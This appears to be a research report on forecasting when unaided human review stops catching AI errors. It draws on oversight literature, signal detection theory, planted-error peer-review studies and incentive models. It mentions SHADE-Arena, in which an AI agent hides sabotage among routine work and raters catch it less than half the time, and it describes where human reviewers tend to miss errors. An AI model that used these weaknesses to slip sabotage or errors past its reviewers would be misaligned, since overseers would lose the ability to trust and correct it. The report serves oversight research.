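# Forecasting when unaided human review stops catching AI errors

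## What it means for human review to catch errors, or to fail

Human review, in which a person looks at an AI system's output and decides whether to accept it, is a common safeguard. In unaided review, the reviewer reads the output and reasons about it, with no AI assistant to point out problems and no automatic check that settles whether the output is correct. A mathematician who checks a proof by reading it line by line, rather than by running it through a program that verifies every step, is reviewing unaided. As AI systems take on harder work and produce more of it, unaided reviewers may miss so many errors that their approval is no longer worth relying on. The forecasting problem is whether anyone can predict when that will happen.

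### Where people rely on review

Developers depend on human judgment when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer a wrong answer that looks right, training makes similar answers more likely.

Evaluation also relies on people, often experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test new methods of supervision in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model with more knowledge than they have, and experts then judge how well the non-experts did. The design works only while there are experts whose judgments are reliable enough to serve as the reference.

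Human review also includes approving finished work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Ordinary users have a similar job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that chatbot providers tell users to check important answers, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, stop to ask their users for permission.

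Regulators rely on the same assumption. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls human review "a load-bearing premise of contemporary AI governance".

The date when human review fails matters partly because the failure would be hard to notice. A reviewer who misses an error signs the same approval as a reviewer who had no error to find, so the paperwork looks equally good before and after. Replacements also take time to build, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses the proposed ones in production. If a flaw gets into a trained model in the meantime, the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it. But an organisation that gives up human review too early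 would lose a check that still works.

### The origin of the worry

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discussed the problem under the name "scalable oversight", using the example of an office-cleaning robot. A user could best judge the robot's work by spending a few hours inspecting the office, but nobody has time to do that for every training example, so developers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addressed a different obstacle. Some tasks, such as managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can take in enough of what the system sees to judge what it does. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of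 the skills a task requires.

The early papers describe human review failing because reviewers lack time or because they lack understanding. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both as sources of the problem. One can occur before the other, which matters for forecasting.

### Counting what reviewers catch

Three quantities describe how a review performs. The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error before review. Recall is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Calculating any of these requires ground truth, meaning knowledge of which outputs are wrong, obtained independently of the reviewer.

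Establishing which errors a piece of work contains is the expensive part of measuring human review. A log of review comments shows what reviewers found but not what they missed. To find the missed errors, researchers can plant known mistakes in a document or program, pay other experts to examine the same work at length, or wait for errors to surface in use. Knowing only whether the work is right or wrong may still not be enough, because a judge can reject a flawed solution on mistaken grounds. For that reason, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, law and other fields, with expert notes on what the errors are. One of its programming subsets consists entirely of arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. A study that counts such verdicts as catches will overstate recall, probably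 by more on difficult work, where it is easier to suspect an error than to identify it.

### Why recall alone misleads

A reviewer who flags every output has perfect recall but is useless. Something close to this happens in practice, at least among AI reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited recommendations, some correct and some containing a planted error. The five models caught at least 99% of the errors. One of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when each recommendation came with a long account of the checks supposedly performed.

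Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint signals, handles this by separating two things that recall mixes together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. The theory supposes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Flawed outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer picks a level of suspicion, called the criterion, and flags everything above it. How far apart the two groups lie is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

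d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who flags flawed and sound work equally often has a d′ of zero, even if recall is high. With recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. With recall of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.96, it is about 0.58.

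The distinction matters most when recall falls over time. Suppose recall drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If the false-alarm rate has stayed at 0.1, d′ has halved to about 0.76, and the reviewer has become worse at telling flawed work from sound. If the false-alarm rate has meanwhile fallen to 0.02, d′ is still 1.53, and the reviewer can tell them apart as well as before but now wants more evidence before objecting. A manager can shift a criterion with new instructions or incentives, but lost sensitivity is much harder to restore. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) applies this distinction to laboratory studies of attention, many of which report only detection rates. It adds that when false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, so the two explanations become impossible to tell apart.

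If a reviewer catches all ten planted errors in a small test, z(1) is infinite and so is d′. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 0.95. They recommend estimating d′ over several tests rather than one.

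### When recall halves and the work improves

Even a correctly measured fall in recall does not show that the work people accept is getting worse. If 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, a reviewer with recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 catches 12 of the flawed outputs and accepts the other 8. The reviewer also wrongly flags 8 of the 80 sound outputs and accepts the other 72. That makes 80 accepted outputs, of which 8, or 10%, are flawed.

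Now a better model replaces the old one. Only 2 outputs in 100 are flawed, but these flaws are harder to see, so recall drops to 0.3. The figures below are averages per 100 outputs.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs before review | 20 | 2 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Flawed outputs caught | 12 | 0.6 |
| Flawed outputs accepted | 8 | 1.4 |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | 8 | 9.8 |
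| All outputs accepted | 80 | 89.6 |
| Flawed share of accepted outputs | 10% | 1.6% |

Recall has halved, yet accepted work contains about a sixth as many flaws, so someone could reasonably say that review has failed while denying that accepted work is worse. With the older model, the reviewer cut the flawed share from 20% to 10%. With the better model, the same effort cuts it from 2% to 1.6%, and only about one flag in 17 is correct. Nearly all of the improvement in accepted work comes from the better model.

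The flawed share of accepted work can also rise without the reviewer getting worse. If people respond to better models by giving them harder tasks, the error rate on those tasks may rise. With recall steady at 0.6 and 40 flawed outputs in 100, 23% of accepted work is flawed.

This arithmetic applies a single recall figure to the model's errors, which is safe only if someone measured recall on errors of that kind. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that the figure may not carry over because some problems are hard for everyone, so checkers tend to be weak in the same places where builders go wrong. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws planted independently. If the 0.6 recall was measured on planted errors and the reviewer catches only 0.4 of the older model's own, the miss rates are 0.4 on planted errors and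 0.6 on the model's own, a ratio of 1.5. Twelve flawed outputs then get through instead of eight, and the flawed share of accepted work is 14% instead of 10%.

### How much recall is enough

Useful recall is the lowest recall, at a stated false-alarm rate and review time, at which a given use of review is still worth relying on. Review fails when its recall falls below that level, which differs between uses because it depends on what a missed error would do and what other protection exists.

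If review is the only check on the better model, with 2% of outputs flawed and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a publisher who tolerates a typo in one document out of 20 needs no review, because the unreviewed work already meets that standard. A software company that tolerates a security flaw in at most one accepted change out of 100 needs recall of about 0.55. An AI developer might want no more than one false claim in 1,000 among the accepted statements that its systems are safe, which would require recall of about 0.96. The reviewer whose recall is 0.3 is inadequate for both the software company and the AI developer. These tolerances are invented, but the recall each one requires follows by arithmetic.

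The floor also rises with the error rate. If 20% of changes carried a security flaw instead of 2%, the software company would need recall of 0.96 rather than 0.55 to keep the same standard. A better model therefore lowers the floor, though it may also lower the reviewer's recall, and review fails only when recall drops below the floor. A forecast that extrapolates recall but holds the floor fixed could put the date years too early. If people keep giving models harder tasks, the forecast could equally put the date too late.

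Stakes affect the reviewer's behaviour as well as the standard. Peh and colleagues give the rule for the best criterion. A reviewer should flag an output when the evidence is β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

β = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (stake on a sound output ÷ stake on a flawed output)

and the stake is the value of deciding correctly plus the cost of deciding wrongly. With 2% of outputs flawed and equal stakes, β is 49. On the bell-curve model, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.53 who follows this rule will catch only about 4% of the flaws, and will be right to do so. Make the stake on a flawed output 49 times larger and β falls to 1. The same reviewer should now catch about 78% of the flaws while wrongly flagging about 22% of sound outputs. A low recall figure taken from an office where false alarms annoy colleagues and misses cost nobody anything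 is therefore weak evidence about what the same people could catch if it mattered.

### Three ways to fail

A reviewer may miss an error because they can't understand the work, have too little time to check it, or have stopped looking carefully. Ghanem treats competence, time and vigilance as separate conditions for effective oversight, each with its own indicator. Separating them is useful for forecasting because they would probably fail at different dates and they have different remedies.

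Christiano and colleagues had in mind a failure of understanding, which more time would do little to fix. To forecast it, one would want to measure the recall of good experts with ample time on progressively harder work, and how fast models are taking on that work, for example by the length of the tasks they can complete. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. If so, recall could fall even on work that is getting no harder. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly by having independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without AI help. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless". That seems too strong, since a reviewer who partly understands a program can still spot some of its faults, but the claim may well be right about the faults that matter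 most.

Human review can also fail because reviewers run out of time. The review budget is the number of expert hours available to check one output, so it halves if the volume of output doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same. Forecasting this failure requires counts of outputs, reviewers and hours, none of which depend on how clever the model is. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work that experts cannot follow. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Hiring more reviewers or checking only a sample could postpone this kind of failure but would do little to prevent the other two.

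Reviewers can become careless even when they have enough knowledge and time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they are approving. It would be useful to measure how reviewers' recall changes over a shift or a year, and as errors become rarer. Short experiments with alert volunteers who know that errors are present tend to miss the effect.

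Similar test scores can result from different kinds of failure. Bowman and colleagues gave people two sets of multiple-choice questions to answer alone. One set drew heavily on specialised knowledge, and four of the five participants averaged 57%. The other was about short stories that any college-educated reader could follow in 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, and four of the five averaged 49%. More time would probably have fixed most of the shortfall on the stories, whereas the specialised questions needed people with the relevant knowledge.

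## Experiments that measure how many errors reviewers catch

A forecast of when human review will fail needs to start from how well it works now. In experiments from well before language models, qualified people reading ordinary human work usually missed more than half of the errors that researchers knew were there, and often more than two thirds. A forecast that assumes careful experts will catch most serious errors until AI output becomes too hard for them would therefore probably start too high.

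### Medical papers with planted errors

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medical journals, because an editor can put known errors into a real paper and send it to real reviewers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, was about to publish, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, a recall of 25%. According to a 1997 editorial in the *BMJ*, nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

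The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither affected the number of weaknesses found, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. According to the abstract for the Peer Review Congress, one group didn't know it was in a study, and its performance did not differ significantly from the others'. So the low recall probably wasn't caused by reviewers knowing that the paper was a test.

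Reviewers who could not see the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.3 to 1.0) as reviewers who could, though both groups found about as many weaknesses. An editor who used rejections to measure error detection would have concluded that the reviewers who could not see the names missed more errors.

William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test in 1998 at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, using an invented manuscript with ten major errors. The 203 reviewers who returned it missed about two thirds of them.

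*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on the largest of these experiments, which began as a test of training. The 607 *BMJ* reviewers each received the same three papers over the course of the study, and every paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. They took their time, averaging about 109 minutes per review without training and 117 minutes with it, according to a systematic review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

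Training improved reviewers' error detection slightly and temporarily. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) found that the two trained groups caught an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of nine major errors soon after training, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. This gain of about one error had disappeared six months later.

### Could the true recall be higher?

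These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the *BMJ*'s reviewers recalled telling the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look for more if they wanted a fuller list. That review gave the editors what they needed, but it would have scored at most three out of eight.

Stopping early probably doesn't explain most of the low recall, however. If it did, reviewers who recommended rejection would have reported fewer errors than the others, but Schroter and colleagues found that they reported more. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted its biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers who wanted the paper published after corrections had good reason to list what needed correcting,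 so most of the errors they left out were probably ones they had missed.

Planted errors may also be unnaturally hard to find, but the limited evidence on natural errors doesn't suggest that reviewers catch a larger share of them. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Many reporting deficiencies are omissions, however, and missing information may be easier to overlook than wrong information.

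Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 28.7% chance of catching any given error, together they would catch 64% of errors (1 − 0.713³). In practice, some errors are much easier to spot than others, which reduces the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of catching each of six hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 28.7% of the errors on average, but three reviewers together catch only 54%, because the second and third mostly find the easy errors again.

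*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on the planted-error results using real reviews. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, written by people and by AI systems, of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that the first had raised. If both reviewers drew independently from the same list of equally visible problems, that share would equal the second reviewer's recall, which would then be about 26%, close to the planted-error results.

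The agreement may be partly luck. The list of criticisms includes suggestions and matters of taste, and editors often pick reviewers with different specialities, which reduces the overlap even if each reviewer is thorough.

False alarms are harder to count in this kind of study because nobody knows how many sound passages a reviewer could have wrongly criticized. Kim and colleagues come closest to counting them. They found that even for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, only 48.2% of criticisms were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The rest were not all false alarms, because a valid criticism with too little evidence also failed the test.

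### Programs with known bugs

Software engineers have studied the same question since the 1970s. In a software inspection, people read a program or design document to look for defects, usually before anyone runs the code. In 1978 Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced programmers a short program with 15 known errors. On average they found about a third of them. Some of the programmers read and discussed the program in teams of three, and those teams still found fewer than six.

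Later experiments produced similar figures. In 2006, Per Runeson and colleagues surveyed them and concluded that inspectors typically found 25% to 50% of defects, while testers who ran the software found 30% to 60%. Many of these experiments used students and small programs, so the figures may not apply to professional code review on a large system.

Still, individual medical reviewers and programmers found similar shares of the errors, somewhere between a quarter and a half. If a reviewer caught 40% of the errors in AI output, that would therefore not by itself show that AI had made review worse.

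### Online raters and frontier questions

More recent experiments use tasks on which AI models make many mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people and a model make different errors, in which case combining their judgments could be more accurate than either alone. The researchers gave 1,886 questions from nine existing sources to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and to more than 420 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Three to five people answered each question without help, and the majority answer counted as the human one.

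Accuracy varied widely by test. The majority was right 83.3% of the time on Hidden Agenda, a test of detecting deception, 69.4% on FACTS Search, a set of factual questions, and 61.1% on QuALITY, which requires reading long passages. It was right 44.3% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

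Part of the apparent fall in human performance with difficulty comes from the question format. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The usual correction for guessing, (0.443 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, lowers the majority's score from 44.3% to about 26%. Humanity's Last Exam includes questions without answer options, on which guessing would score close to zero.

Comparing two tests of the same subject is more informative. Hidden Agenda and SHADE-Arena both test whether people can detect deception, but in SHADE-Arena the deceiver is an AI agent that may hide sabotage among routine operations. The majority answer was right only 42.2% of the time on SHADE-Arena, about half the score on Hidden Agenda. Each test had only about 60 questions, so each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, but the gap is too large to be noise. Raters did much worse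 when the deception was buried in technical work than when it resembled everyday fraud.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model was wrong on about 31%, so people correctly answered roughly three in ten of the questions it missed.

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study of tasks closer to AI safety. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from 416 raters, also from Prolific. Each item received three judgments in each of three conditions. Only one condition was unaided, so the unaided results rest on 11,871 judgments. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of items, close to the 65.3% Claude Sonnet achieved on its own.

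The committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of the items it got right. Human errors were correlated with Sonnet's, though less strongly than the errors of Google's Gemini were. The committees' accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong was lower, at 20.6%, when raters were shown several answers that were plausible according to Sonnet.

Unaided raters did much better on one subset, detailed plans for an AI agent, where they correctly identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans. They may simply have called most plans unsafe, though. With either kind of AI help, raters identified fewer of the unsafe plans but judged more of the safe ones correctly, which is some evidence that unaided raters tended to call plans unsafe.

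### Why 36.7% is not a catch rate

In the unaided condition, raters judged each item without seeing Sonnet's answers, and the researchers compared the results afterwards. The 36.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of Sonnet's wrong answers people catch when they review them.

One could turn the figure into a catch rate, or recall, by imagining a reviewer who answers each question alone and flags the model's answer whenever the two differ. On yes-or-no questions, the figure equals recall exactly, because anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. If every item had been a yes-or-no question, recall would have been 0.367 and the false-alarm rate about 0.24, giving a d′ of only 0.38. On questions with more options, a reviewer who chose a different wrong answer from the model's would still flag the error, so recall would be higher than 0.367.

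The 36.7% is also harder to interpret because Sonnet's role varied with the task. On factual questions, Sonnet gave the answer that might be wrong, but on other items it was a second judge of another agent's plan or conversation. The figure therefore mixes cases where people would have corrected an AI's answer with cases where they would have overruled an AI reviewer.

Scores from people who answered questions themselves could be either too low or too high as estimates of how well they would review, because only a reviewer sees a finished answer. That answer may contain a bad step that a reader can spot without being able to solve the problem, but the reader may also come to believe a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people without specialist knowledge long answers written by GPT-4 and told them that the model was right most of the time but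 not always. Participants could check the claims online, and doing so made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

The choice of reviewer matters at least as much. Nearly all of these raters were online workers, and GPQA shows how much difference expertise can make. When David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, experts in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having web access and typically spending more than half an hour per question. These scores are still useful as a measurement of people, though they are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI.

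The way GPQA Diamond's questions were selected makes it harder to compare the original non-experts' scores with newer results. Experts could answer the questions and most of the original non-experts could not, so those non-experts scored only about 22%. Selecting questions that one group failed lowers that group's score, and a new group will tend to do better on the same questions. This is probably why the individual online raters in the study by Xu and colleagues scored 38.3%, rather than because they were better at science.

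### Experts checking flawed AI solutions

The evidence closest to expert review of AI work comes from *FindTheFlaws*, the collection of annotated solutions described earlier. Its experts examined finished work, some of it sound and some flawed, so the results include both recall and false alarms. (The published tables treat sound work as the positive class. What they call specificity is therefore the recall of flaws, and the false-alarm rate is one minus what they call recall.)

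The medical test was the hardest for its experts. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians assess GPT-4's long written answers to multiple-choice medical questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The clinician whose judgments served as the baseline flagged 44.4% of the flawed answers and 8.1% of the sound ones. This clinician could tell good answers from bad (d′ of about 1.26) but missed more than half of the flawed ones.

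Even 44.4% may be too high, because the researchers dropped 97 of the 319 questions when neither of the two clinicians assigned to each had chosen the official answer. Some of those official answers may have been wrong, or may have reflected American practice when most of the clinicians worked in Britain. Other questions were presumably just hard, and clinicians would probably have accepted GPT-4's mistakes on them.

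Warning the clinicians partway through was not enough to fix this. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that GPT-4 was right on only 20% of the set. The one clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%. Agreement among the others, who shared the second set of reviews, barely changed, from 53.7% to 54.1%. If the model really was right on 20% of those questions, anyone who agreed with it 54% of the time must have accepted at least two in five of its wrong answers. These clinicians had half an hour and had been told that most answers were wrong, so lack of time or attention is not a very convincing explanation. They probably lacked the knowledge or sources they needed to settle the questions.

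Programmers did far better when they reviewed short solutions to programming-competition problems. GPT-4 had inserted a bug into half of the solutions and then failed to detect it. The programmers caught 97.8% of the flawed programs and wrongly rejected 0.9% of the sound ones. But to reject a program, they had to supply a test case that it failed, which makes the task closer to testing than to unaided review. The result does show that a person with a good way to check can easily catch bugs that are too subtle for a model.

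The programmers found it harder to assess arguments about the programs. They rejected 91.6% of the arguments that reached the wrong verdict on a program, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, but identified the flaw in only 59.6% of them. When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, they identified the flaw just 26.4% of the time. An AI model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw, and an argument may have several, so some of the missed flaws could reflect differences in description. Those differences are less likely to explain the drop from 59.6% to 26.4%, since both figures came from the same grading method. The drop suggests that bad reasoning is much harder to notice when its conclusion is correct.

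Experts in other fields judged arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one sentence at a time. A lawyer caught 81.6% of the flawed sentences about contract and evidence law. Three clinicians, deciding by majority vote, caught 89.7% of those about surgery. An expert in Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar, caught 86.7%. False-alarm rates ranged from 1.2% to 8.5%.

These scores are impressive next to the 25% to 33% for journal reviewers, but the task was easier in at least one respect. The experts had to give a verdict on every sentence, so they didn't have to search thousands of words for errors that could be anywhere, as journal reviewers do. The scoring also left out sentences on which the reviewers who established the ground truth disagreed, about a fifth of the sentences in both law and surgery. These were presumably the hardest to judge.

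### Recall against difficulty

The table summarizes the main results. Where people answered questions instead of checking work, the figure is the share they got right. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Reviewer | Task | Measure of difficulty | Time | Recall or share right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | Journal reviewers | Medical paper, 8 planted weaknesses | — | — | 25% | — |
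| Baxt and colleagues | Journal reviewers | Invented paper, 10 major errors | — | — | About 33% | — |
| Schroter and colleagues | Journal reviewers | 3 papers, 9 major errors each | — | About 110 minutes on average | 29–33% | — |
| Runeson and colleagues | Programmers and students | Inspection experiments | — | Varied | 25–50% | — |
| Recchia and colleagues | One clinician | GPT-4's medical answers | GPT-4 wrong on 80% before exclusions | Median 29 minutes | 44.4% | 8.1% |
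| Recchia and colleagues | One lawyer | Sentences of legal argument | — | — | 81.6% | 3.6% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Three clinicians | Sentences of surgical argument | — | — | 89.7% | 8.5% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Programmers | Short programs | GPT-4 missed the bugs | — | 97.8% | 0.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | Three online raters | Detailed unsafe agent plans | — | — | 89.7% | — |
| Shi and colleagues | Three online raters | Mixed safety tasks | Sonnet wrong | — | 36.7% right | — |
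| Xu and colleagues | Majority of online raters | Hidden Agenda | GPT-5-mini 81.7% right | — | 83.3% right | — |
| Xu and colleagues | Majority of online raters | GPQA Diamond | GPT-5-mini 68.2% right | — | 44.3% right | — |
| Xu and colleagues | Majority of online raters | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5-mini 19.3% right | — | 12.5% right | — |

These results cannot show how recall changes with difficulty, because the reviewer, the task and what counts as a catch usually all change from one row to the next. Experts had their lowest recall on ordinary medical papers and some of their highest on specialised legal and surgical arguments, so a curve fitted to these results would mostly show the effect of how much text the reviewer had to search.

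Model accuracy is the nearest thing to a common scale of difficulty, but it's a poor one, because a task that is hard for a model doesn't necessarily produce a result that is hard for a person to check. Programmers who could write a test had no trouble with a bug that GPT-4 missed, while clinicians failed to catch GPT-4's medical mistakes half the time. None of the rows measures difficulty by how long the work would take a skilled person, which a forecast based on time horizons would need.

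The narrower comparisons do support a downward slope. Raters from the same pool did much worse on hidden sabotage than on simpler deception, and programmers did much worse when a flawed argument reached the right conclusion. But each comparison has only two points, with no measured distance between them, so anyone fitting a curve has to assume its steepness.

Researchers would get better data by giving the same experts a fixed amount of time to check AI work of increasing length, containing errors at known locations. *SciReview* (2026) provides a suitable method. Specialists planted plausible conceptual errors in research texts and tested whether AI models could find them. GPT-5.4 found 62% on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified an attempt. Running the same test on unaided experts, using texts that took different amounts of time to produce, would show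 how the share of errors they catch changes with production time.

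## How errors change as models improve

A recall figure measures how well reviewers catch one set of errors, and better models will make a different set. Errors will probably become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare errors. Training may also remove only the mistakes that people notice. And models may make mistakes that no human colleague would, which reviewers have had no practice in spotting. Any of these changes could lower recall even if reviewers stayed as capable as they are today.

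### Missing what is rare

Most of the evidence on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people a simulated baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards are also prone to it.

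When targets are rare, people miss them mostly because they become more reluctant to report one, rather than less able to see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity barely changed (0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.8 is probably too high, but the shift itself is hard to doubt.

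This reluctance has been hard to fix. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, though this also produced more false alarms. Larger rewards for rare targets also improve detection, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

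The size of the effect is less clear for people reviewing AI output. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in studies where participants learned after every trial whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people shift the opposite way, including more borderline cases when a category becomes rare. Reviewers of AI work seldom learn whether each approval was right, so their criterion might rise less than a laboratory searcher's. But a programmer whose approved code usually runs without trouble keeps getting apparent confirmation, because an error that hasn't surfaced yet looks the same as no error. The pooled experiments also used pictures, shapes and letters, and few tested targets rarer than 1 in 100. The size of the effect in baggage screening therefore can't be assumed to hold for the review of proofs or programs.

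### Paying people to stay alert

Reviewers also have less reason to make an effort when errors are rare. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, worked out that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable, according to the school's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A firm may then rationally prefer a less reliable AI, or stop checking and accept occasional failures.

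Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, which shows where the cost comes from. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). An employer who cannot see effort pays an amount R for every output that turns out correct. Extra effort changes the outcome only when the AI was wrong, so the reviewer keeps adding effort until

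p × R × q′(e) = c′(e)

where q′ and c′ are the extra chance of a catch and the extra cost that come with a little more effort. If p falls to a tenth of its former value, R must be ten times as large to keep effort where it was. In a simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, a recall of 50% requires a payment of 5 units per correct output when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 units when it errs 1% of the time. Cleverer pay schemes can slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on accuracy can keep the cost from growing without limit as errors vanish.

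The proof assumes that pay never goes below zero. If an employer could fine reviewers for missed errors, the fine would need to be ten times as large in the second case, but reviewers would pay it a tenth as often, so their expected cost would stay the same. Professional liability works somewhat like this, which may be why the problem looks worse for annotators paid by the item than it would for an engineer who signs off on a bridge.

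Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors in a small share of the work and paying a bonus for each one caught. The incentive then depends on the number of planted errors rather than on how often the AI fails. In the same simple case, planting errors in 5% of outputs and paying 10 units per catch keeps recall at 50% however good the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. It may also work no better than adding a reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, according to its full title, that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

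Some experimental evidence supports the claim that better AI makes people try less. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that the recruiters with the better AI judged less accurately than those with the worse one, spent less time on each résumé and did not improve with practice.

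### Doctors and a failing AI

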